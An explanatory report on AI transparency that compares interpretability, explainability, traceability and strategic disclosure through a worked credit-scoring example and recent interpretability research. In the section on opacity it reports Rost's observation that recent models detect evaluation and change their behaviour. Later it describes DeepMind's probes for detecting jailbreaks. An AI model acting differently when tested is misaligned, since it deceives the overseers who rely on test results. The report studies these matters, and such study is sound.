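# Interpretability, explainability, traceability and strategic disclosure: four ways to make AI transparent

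## What do people ask for when they ask AI to be transparent?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the general aim of letting people find out what they need to know about an AI system. A doctor may want to know why a program flagged a scan. An accident investigator wants to know which version of the software was running that day, and a journalist wants to know what a company tested before it released a product. A customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check wants to know the reason. No single document or technique provides all this information. Developers and researchers have four different practices for providing it: interpretability (understanding the model itself), explainability (giving reasons for its outputs), traceability (keeping records) and strategic disclosure (choosing what to reveal).

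### Models, agents and the people around them

Most current AI systems contain a model, which is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, meaning individual pieces of information such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one point in a picture. The model combines the features using weights, numbers that fix how much each feature counts. A very simple credit model might compute

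score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × years in current job) + (w₃ × unpaid debts)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. The developer does not have to pick them by hand. In training, a program works through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the weights, over and over, until the scores fit the outcomes better. Anyone can read the result: if w₃ is a large negative number, unpaid debts count heavily against the applicant.

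A neural network chains together many sums of this kind in layers, with a further small calculation between the layers. It can have billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule that a person could state. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) describe the internal parameters as virtually incomprehensible for humans. They repeat the well-known example of an image classifier for dogs and wolves that can mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A developer who looked only at how often the classifier was right might never notice that it was relying on the snow.

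A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots run on such models. An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools to search a database, send a message or run code. Agents add to what people may need to find out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. For example, somebody may have to account separately for a sentence recommending a refund and for the refund itself.

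The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to work in an organisation, the user operates it, the affected person lives with the result, and the regulator enforces the applicable rules. (The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer or vendor.) One company can fill several of these roles. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a real AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before putting it into use. They argue that a candidate who asks "Why was I rejected?" is asking about the whole process, including the acceptance criteria, the competing applicants and the human decisions, and that a vendor's report on the model's accuracy doesn't answer the question. They conclude that transparency is a relation rather than a property, meaning that a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that it contains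 answers to the questions that role entitles them to ask.

### A popular principle with no fixed content

Most ethics guidelines for AI include transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 guidelines from around the world, written by companies, governments, professional bodies and others. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, and privacy in 47.

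The count of 73 somewhat overstates the agreement, because Jobin and colleagues grouped together mentions of explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication, disclosure and several other terms. The issuers of the guidelines also differed on what should be communicated. Some wanted the source code, others a notice that AI was in use, the evidence for using it, its limitations, the applicable laws, the party responsible, or the money invested in AI. Audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations. Technical solutions were suggested mostly by the private sector, perhaps because a company can build these itself, whereas an audit gives outsiders access.

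More recent evidence suggests that people disagree less about the purpose of transparency than about how to achieve it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, chiefly accuracy and privacy. The sample is not representative (the team found most of its policymakers through personal contacts), but the result is plausible. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer and an engineer looking for a fault may both care about accuracy but need different information. Broad support for transparency has not made companies more open. Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index on which developers' average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

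### How official bodies divide it up

Three public bodies have tried to break the principle into parts, and the parts do not line up.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI split transparency into traceability, explainability and communication in its 2019 ethics guidelines, according to a summary by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection. Traceability means documenting the datasets, the data labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later work out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers the technical process and the human choices around it, including the organisation's reasons for using the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do.

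The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, is more explicit about the limits of transparency. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* pairs transparency with "responsible disclosure". Transparency here includes telling people that AI is in use and how developers build, train and run the system. It "does not in general" include source code or proprietary datasets, because these may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may be trade secrets. The first reason is weak when the reader is a regulator's engineer who can read code, but the second still applies. The OECD defines explainability separately, as a way for affected people to understand how an outcome came about and to challenge it. It warns that developers may have to cut the number of variables to what a human can follow, and lose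 some accuracy as a result.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the neatest scheme. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST ties explainability to the mechanisms by which a system operates and interpretability to the meaning of its output, but many researchers would swap the two terms. Two years earlier, a draft taxonomy of AI risks (NIST, 2021) had defined transparency much more narrowly, as a matter of whether the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. NIST is now revising the whole framework, so the definitions may change again.

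### Sorting the words by the questions behind them

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt acknowledges that these terms do not yet have broadly agreed definitions and starts from the questions people ask. Interpretability concerns how a model functions and how it produced a specific output. Ideally, a human can grasp the full set of causes of an output; a more modest test is whether a well-informed person could consistently predict what the model will do. Mittelstadt reserves the word transparency for the institutions and processes around the model, including how people designed and tested the system and how they govern it. Traceability concerns the information an investigator needs to examine the system's behaviour.

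The narrow use of "transparency" is helpful because it keeps a company's paperwork from being mistaken for insight into its model, but only a minority use the word this way. The EU expert group puts explanation and record-keeping under transparency. Beaudouin and colleagues put at least explanation there, and treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. They also mention writers who do the reverse and make transparency a part of explainability. Another much-cited scheme, by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, puts interpretability at the top, with transparency and after-the-fact explanation beneath it. Even specialists confuse these terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) now carries two corrections that its authors added after publication. It had mistakenly put explainability at the top of Lipton's scheme and presented another paper's definition of interpretability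 as a definition of explainability.

The wider sense is more useful here because laws and principles mostly use it. Transparency is therefore the general aim, and the four practices are ways to achieve it.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works internally. The three-weight credit score is highly interpretable, while a large neural network is barely interpretable. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance and traceability for language models, describes interpretability as an inherent quality that developers typically achieve by design. This report uses a slightly wider definition that also includes what researchers learn by studying the internals of a network that nobody designed to be readable.

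Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for an output, whether or not anyone understands the model. Many methods compute an explanation after the output, without examining the model's internal workings. An applicant who hears "your unpaid debts were too high" has an explanation, but it may not be the true one.

Traceability means having records that let someone reconstruct the data, versions, events and people behind an output or action. These include logs of what a program did, recorded as it ran, and documents on where the training data came from.

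Strategic disclosure means choosing what to reveal, to whom, when and in what detail, whatever the motive. A developer practises it by keeping quiet about a security flaw until engineers have fixed it, or by leaving an embarrassing test result out of a report.

The table shows roughly where each of the four questions falls in the other three schemes. The fit is loose in places, especially in the last row, because none of them treats choosing what to reveal as a separate practice.

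| Question | Term used here | EU expert group | NIST | Mittelstadt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model work inside? | Interpretability | Explainability | Explainability | Interpretability |
| Why this output? | Explainability | Explainability | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| What data, versions, events and people lay behind it? | Traceability | Traceability | Transparency | Traceability |
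| What does the organisation tell, and to whom? | Strategic disclosure | Communication | Transparency | Transparency |

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people cannot see into AI systems, and Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues build on them in *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (2023). First, companies and governments keep things secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read code or models. Third, machine learning at scale works through mathematics that does not match the way humans reason about meaning, so even experts with full access may not understand how a system works.

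When a system is opaque because its workings are kept secret, the remedy is disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use although the court could not verify the method. It required written warnings and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence. Rost points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access, so the obstacle is legal. It is also hard to remove, because *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) notes that companies and governments have clear interests in keeping this kind of opacity.

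For people without technical training, the relevant practice is explainability, which means giving reasons in ordinary language. Education might also help, but Larsson and colleagues are wary of relying on it, because a policy of improving everyone's "AI literacy" can shift responsibility for scrutiny from authorities and companies to individual users.

People ask for interpretability when a model is too complex to understand. Even if a developer discloses every weight of a neural network, readers will struggle to work out from several billion numbers how it produces its outputs. After-the-fact explanations can partly help, usually by approximating the model with something simpler, but the approximation may be wrong about the particular case being explained.

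Traceability does not clearly correspond to any of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, because secrecy, lack of skill and complexity all presuppose that the information exists. If a deployer never recorded which version of a model was running, or what data it received, there is nothing to disclose or interpret. Mittelstadt makes the related point that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data.

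Burrell's list may also be too short for the newest systems. Rost observes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this. Rost bases the argument on six cases, which no one else rated, and presents the patterns as hypotheses. Still, if a system behaves differently under test, the public will not learn how it behaves the rest of the time from the test results, even if they are published in full.

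Success at one practice therefore does not imply success at another. A company could keep the three-weight credit model secret, and it would still be perfectly interpretable. An agent's log might list every command the agent ran without giving a reason for any of them. There is evidence of the same gap in published documentation. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside their models, with a set of ethical requirements. The most common transparency topic was what a model can and cannot do, and none of the cards contained any information on explainability.

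## How do the four practices differ when applied to one decision?

The credit score described earlier had three weights but no numbers. Here is an invented rule of the same kind, with numbers:

score = (5 × years at address) − (15 × missed payments) + (0.02 × monthly income in euros)

The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. One applicant has lived at her address for 1 year, has 2 missed payments on file and earns 2,400 euros a month. Her score is 5 − 30 + 48 = 23, so the lender refuses her.

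### Reading the rule

This model is about as interpretable as a model can be, because anyone can predict the lender's decision about any applicant with simple arithmetic. The weights also show what the lender cares about. One missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, as much as three years at an address or 750 euros of monthly income would add. Even before the lender has scored anyone, a reader may object that this is too harsh, or that people who have just moved start at a disadvantage whatever their reason for moving.

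The formula also contains a mistake. It gives someone with no income who has spent eight years at one address and never missed a payment a score of exactly 40, which is enough to get the loan. The lender's past decisions would show this only if such a person had already applied, and no explanation of this applicant's refusal would mention it. A tester might find the mistake by chance while trying unusual inputs, but someone reading the formula can find it in a minute.

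### Explaining the 23 points

The rule covers every applicant, but this applicant wants to understand her own score. One way to explain it is to compare it with someone else's, such as the average applicant's. Suppose the average applicant has 5 years at their address, 0.4 missed payments and an income of 2,500 euros.

| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
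| Years at address | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −6 | −24 |
| Monthly income | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| Score | 23 | 69 | −46 |

Missed payments did the most damage, the short stay at her address did almost as much, and her income did hardly any.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of answer, the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The applicant was 17 points short of the 40 she needed. With no missed payments she would have scored 53, but with one fewer she would have scored only 38. An extra 850 euros of monthly income would also have been enough, as would 3.4 more years of residence. One fewer missed payment combined with 100 euros more a month would have brought her to exactly 40.

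Both explanations are true, though they seem to disagree about income. Income accounts for only 2 of the 46 points between her and the average, yet a large enough raise would have got her the loan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) attributes the difference to purpose. A comparison with the average works more like a justification, because it shows what counted most against a person, while a counterfactual is advice for the next application.

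The reasons for a refusal also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that duty, allows them to use the average of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the people who barely passed have on average 3 years at their address, 1.6 missed payments and an income of 2,500 euros, which gives a score of 41. Compared with them, the applicant loses 10 points for her time at her address, 6 for missed payments and 2 for income. Her time at her address is now the main reason for the refusal, although nothing about her or the rule has changed.

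Still, an explanation gives her grounds for appeal that she could not get from the formula alone. She would have scored 43 and passed if she had lived at her address for five years, the average. If she moved only because her old home burned down, she has a good case for an exception.

The counterfactuals are less reliable as advice than the arithmetic suggests. Barocas and colleagues point out that people often can't change one feature without changing others. If the applicant takes a job in another city that pays 850 euros more, her years at the address drop to zero and she scores 35. If she stays put for two years and gets a raise of 350 euros, she scores 40, though neither change would have been enough alone. The lender may also have replaced the rule by then. Barocas and colleagues note a proposal by Wachter's team to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes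 the stated change gets the loan even if the model has since changed.

### Finding the wrong record

Suppose a credit bureau, which collects payment histories and supplies them to lenders, put another woman's account in the applicant's file because the two share a name, and both missed payments were the other woman's. The lender's log would accurately show that it received the figure 2 from the bureau on a certain day and applied the current version of the rule. To find the mistake, somebody would have to check the bureau's source record and compare the account holder's date of birth with the applicant's. The applicant's correct score was 53, and the lender should have approved the loan. If the bureau removes only one of the two missed payments, her score stays at 38 and the lender refuses her again.

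Neither the rule nor the explanation could reveal this. The formula is the same whoever missed the payments. The explanation correctly shows that two missed payments lowered the score by 24, but it starts from the same wrong number of missed payments. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes counterfactual explanations as always truthful about the underlying model, because they use the model's actual predictions. This is an advantage over methods that only approximate the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the data about the person were right.

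An explanation can show her which data to check. Wachter and colleagues call this a guided audit of the data. Without one, they note, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items an organisation holds on them for inaccuracies.

The example is invented, but the error is familiar. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), a US advocacy group, lists "mixed files", which contain other people's information, among the common faults in credit reports. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that one in five US consumers had an error on at least one of their three credit reports, and that 5% had an error that could make them pay more for things like car loans. These figures cover all errors, so mixed files must be rarer. Incorrect information was also the most common credit-reporting complaint of 2025 in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). But the agency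 says that credit-repair companies and other third parties have helped increase the number of complaints, so that number is weak evidence of how many errors there are.

Records of whether people have tried to correct their credit reports are also unreliable. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares what consumers and the three big credit bureaus said about whether the consumer had already disputed the problem. About 90% of consumers said they had. Experian recently confirmed this at about the same rate, Equifax in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Some consumers may misremember, but that hardly explains such a wide gap between companies doing the same job. Complaining also doesn't guarantee a correction. ProPublica, a US news organisation, found that by October 2025 TransUnion was resolving complaints in customers' favour about half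 as often as before that summer.

### Choosing what to tell her

The lender has three true counterfactuals and must decide which to put in its letter. If it writes only that she would have qualified with 850 euros more a month, she checks her payslip, finds that 2,400 is right, and has nothing to contest. The same happens if it mentions only her address. If it mentions the missed payments, she knows at once that something is wrong, because she has never missed one. Only this counterfactual leads her to the error, though it would be useless as advice because nobody can go back and pay an old bill on time.

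A lender might reasonably pick income because it looks like the easiest thing to change. Cynthia Rudin objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the explanation should offer the change the applicant would find least burdensome, and that it is unclear in advance which change that is.

A program that searches for the smallest change still depends on a human choice, because the programmer has to decide how to compare euros with years. In this example, the raise is the smaller change if the programmer counts a year at the address as equal to more than 250 euros of monthly income, and the wait is smaller if the figure is below 250. Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that scored law students. The explanations mostly altered the students' grade averages under one measure of distance, but left the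 grades alone and altered the entrance-exam scores under another.

The lender might also mention income because disputes about payment records take up staff time. The letter would be the same, so the applicant could not tell which motive the lender had. Mittelstadt warns that someone can mislead even with an accurate explanation, by selecting the causes that suit them.

US rules limit this somewhat. A lender could not send the income-only letter as its statement of reasons, because the CFPB requires it to disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant would therefore learn that her payment history mattered, which is enough for her to dispute it, but not that a clean record would have got her the loan.

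Stating all three counterfactuals would help her more but reveal more about the lender's model. If either 850 euros more in monthly income or 3.4 more years at her address would close the gap, and she assumes that the score is a simple sum, she can work out that the lender counts a year at an address the same as 250 euros of monthly income. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations of this kind could let outsiders reconstruct the model, and doubt that firms will offer them freely.

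The lender must also decide who sees the rule. If the applicant sees it, she can enter her own facts, get a score of 53, and conclude that the lender used a wrong figure. She can also challenge the weights. If only a regulator sees it, the regulator's staff can spot the loophole for people without an income and check whether the rule disadvantages recent immigrants, but they won't know that this applicant always paid her bills. Publishing the rule would let journalists and rejected applicants check it themselves. It would also help competitors, and some people would surely keep their parents' address on file to get the points.

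### The same refusal from a model with billions of weights

If the lender replaces the rule with a very large neural network, the applicant can no longer work out her correct score by hand, even if she has all the weights.

The division into −20, −24 and −2 also fails for a neural network. Under the simple rule, two missed payments lower the score by 30 points whatever the applicant earns. In a neural network, their effect can depend on her income, her address and everything else in the file. There is therefore no single obvious way to divide the difference in score among these factors, and the general formulas for doing so depend on choices about how to divide it.

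Counterfactuals are more reliable, because the lender can test them by changing an input and running the model again. But the applicant can no longer be sure that if some increase in an input helps, a larger one will too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. If a network treated years at an address the same way, 3.4 more years might win her the loan, but five more might lose it. A model with hundreds of inputs would also give the lender far more than three true counterfactuals to choose from.

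Traceability still works almost as well, because the other woman's missed payments don't belong in the applicant's file, whatever model uses them. The lender can correct the figure and rerun the decision if it kept the version of the model that made the decision. But if similar mistakes got into the training data, they may have affected the model's weights, and correcting one applicant's file won't undo that.

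The four practices also tend to have different audiences. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, treats transparency for users and affected people, transparency for experts, and auditability as separate matters. The table sorts the credit example similarly. Its last row concerns the lender's choices about what to disclose, so only someone who can compare the letter with what the lender held back can catch the error.

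| Practice | Question answered | Object examined | Usual audience | An error that only this practice catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How does the rule turn facts into scores? | The formula and its weights | Developers and expert reviewers | People with no income can pass after eight years at one address |
| Explainability | Why did this applicant score 23? | One score and the factors behind it | The applicant | A move forced by a fire tipped this applicant's score below 40 |
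| Traceability | Where did the figures come from? | Logs and source records | Auditors and investigators | The missed payments belong to someone else |
| Strategic disclosure | What did the lender reveal, and to whom? | The letter, compared with what the lender knows | Regulators and courts | A true letter about income leaves out the missed payments |

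## Can people understand the model itself?

A developer who wants an understandable model can build one simple enough to read, like the lender's three-weight rule. Such models work well for data that fit in a spreadsheet. The developer can also train a large neural network and let researchers work out afterwards what its parts do, which is called mechanistic interpretability. This research has produced some convincing findings about language models, but they cover only part of what any model does, and few people outside the field can understand them.

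### Three kinds of understanding

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things people might mean when they say they understand how a model works. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it always arrives at the same solution.

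The lender's rule is simulatable and decomposable. It would also have algorithmic transparency if a standard linear method had picked its weights. A large neural network appears to have none of these three properties, although Lipton remarks that humans have none of them either.

Even simple types of model can be hard to understand. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they had asthma. This was true in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to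 decide who needed urgent care would have put them in danger. Someone who can read the model can spot this problem if they know enough medicine to find the prediction odd.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model from the start, instead of a black box with a separate explanation attached.

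Part of the argument is about the people who use the score. COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to estimate reoffending, doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that alongside the score, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

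Rudin's alternative comes from a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if this removes at least one percentage point of errors. For data from Broward County in Florida, it produced a list of three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS.

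Anyone can see that the list treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, and object to it. But experts designed COMPAS from surveys without using machine learning, so matching its accuracy doesn't prove that three rules can match the best black box. Rudin's better evidence is other research in which readable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

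Readable models have drawbacks. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and few organisations employ people who know how to build one. A company also can't easily charge for a list that fits on an index card. Rudin therefore suggests a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

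### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Rudin's team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

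There is also a theoretical reason to think that a simple model can be about as accurate as a complex one. Statisticians call the collection of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data the Rashomon set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that if this set is large, then under suitable assumptions it contains a simple model. Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise makes the set large. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that no lender can foresee, so many different models will predict it about equally well. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms. If they all perform about the same, a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist.

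Much of the practical evidence concerns additive models, which loosen the lender's rule by replacing each weight with a curve:

score = f₁(years at address) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(monthly income)

A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, that a tenth year at an address adds less than the second. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark on 20 datasets in which seven additive models were competitive in accuracy with five black-box models.

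In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their results can't settle the dispute. But they found that no interpretable method was consistently best at sorting cases into two categories, such as "repays" and "defaults". A lender that finds one interpretable model inaccurate therefore can't conclude that it needs a black box, because another interpretable model might be accurate enough.

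*XNNTab* (2025), however, presents a neural network with an added component that makes its internal features readable. It was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets its developers tried, which suggests that those models do not reach the accuracy the data allow. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive interpretable models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together.

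Some of the models that do well in these comparisons may be unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with pairwise terms often learn shapes too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what experts know. Koike's own model allows only simple, smooth bumps. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and almost as accurate as those with pairwise terms. A readable model therefore seems to lose little accuracy on this kind of data, but it can lose some.

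The case is harder to make for images, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's answer is to build networks that use case-based reasoning, so the user can see which known examples a new picture resembles. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that such networks have been as accurate as unconstrained ones. However, they are only partly readable, because a deep network still computes the resemblance.

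Rudin's approach works least well for language. A word's meaning depends on other words, sometimes pages away, and additive models leave out these interactions. Anyone who wants to understand a chatbot has to study the network its developers built.

### Why single neurons can mislead

The small sums inside a neural network are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Researchers have tried to study networks by picking a neuron, seeing which inputs activate it and naming it after them. But they kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. A well-known one, in an image model, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

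The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons, and a cat produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a boat (0.7, 0.7). Someone who watches only the first neuron sees it respond to cats and boats and can't find a common theme, because the network represents each concept as a pattern across neurons. This works as long as cats and cars rarely appear together, since (0.7, 0.7) could also mean a bit of both.

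To recover the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from those features. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features, with λ setting how much this matters. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from a cat feature and a car feature, each at strength 0.7, for a penalty of 1.4λ. A single boat feature at strength 1 does the job for a penalty of only λ, so training favours the boat. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a label.

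This formula does not check whether the features are the ones the original network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Features may be easier or harder to recover from a real language model, but a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that they are right.

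### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in between for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

They first built a replacement model, described in Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It swaps some of the network's components for a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained to do the same job with features that are easier to read. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the team calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output. They drew the result as an attribution graph, in which points are features and lines are influences, then removed the unimportant parts and grouped related features by hand. The graph also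 includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This suggests the model was not relying only on a memorised phrase, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this path.

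Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team had to test the path in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they turned off the Texas features and turned on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

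This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real. The swap is the most persuasive part, because the team could predict the new answer. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the method guarantees that an intervention will have certain effects inside the model. The researchers acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

A less expected finding from the same method was that features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were already active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Changing these features changed how the line ended. The team found such features in about half the poems it examined.

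These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

Automation has since reduced that obstacle. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the model found the intermediate step in 97. They then had it annotate 1,000 graphs for ordinary Wikipedia text and used another model to pick out interesting ones for human review. This makes graphs easier to produce and sort, but they still miss parts of the computation.

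### Google DeepMind's negative results

A method that produces interesting findings about poems may still not be useful in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well sparse autoencoders could be used to detect harmful user requests from a model's activations. They included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and held some back to test the detectors on new ones.

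The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations built much like the lender's credit score, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

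The autoencoders did help in one respect, by revealing that harmful and harmless examples in the dataset differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could therefore have scored well without recognising harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover such problems.

The comparison is a little unfair if the aim is understanding. Engineers can use a probe to detect that a request is probably harmful without learning what the model does with that information, and they have to know what to look for before they can train one. Still, features that captured the model's real concepts should have been useful here. The DeepMind team gave further research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider retreat in *A Pragmatic Vision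 for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems on which they could measure progress. Others kept using sparse autoencoders, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson still called them valuable in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of research notes from Anthropic.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Some work from 2026 reopens the question of whether researchers needed the second network. Part of it relies on a new tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding the noisiest groups of positions, though they call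 the result preliminary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the lens to look at what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model, adds the word "John" in response to both a question about password cracking, where it refers to the program John the Ripper, and a question about the Gospels, where it refers to the evangelist. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

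Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further and argues that superposition was largely a misreading of the evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first popularized the idea, but now says that nothing in the network used the supposed hidden pattern. On this account, neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings because they start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains those letters. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

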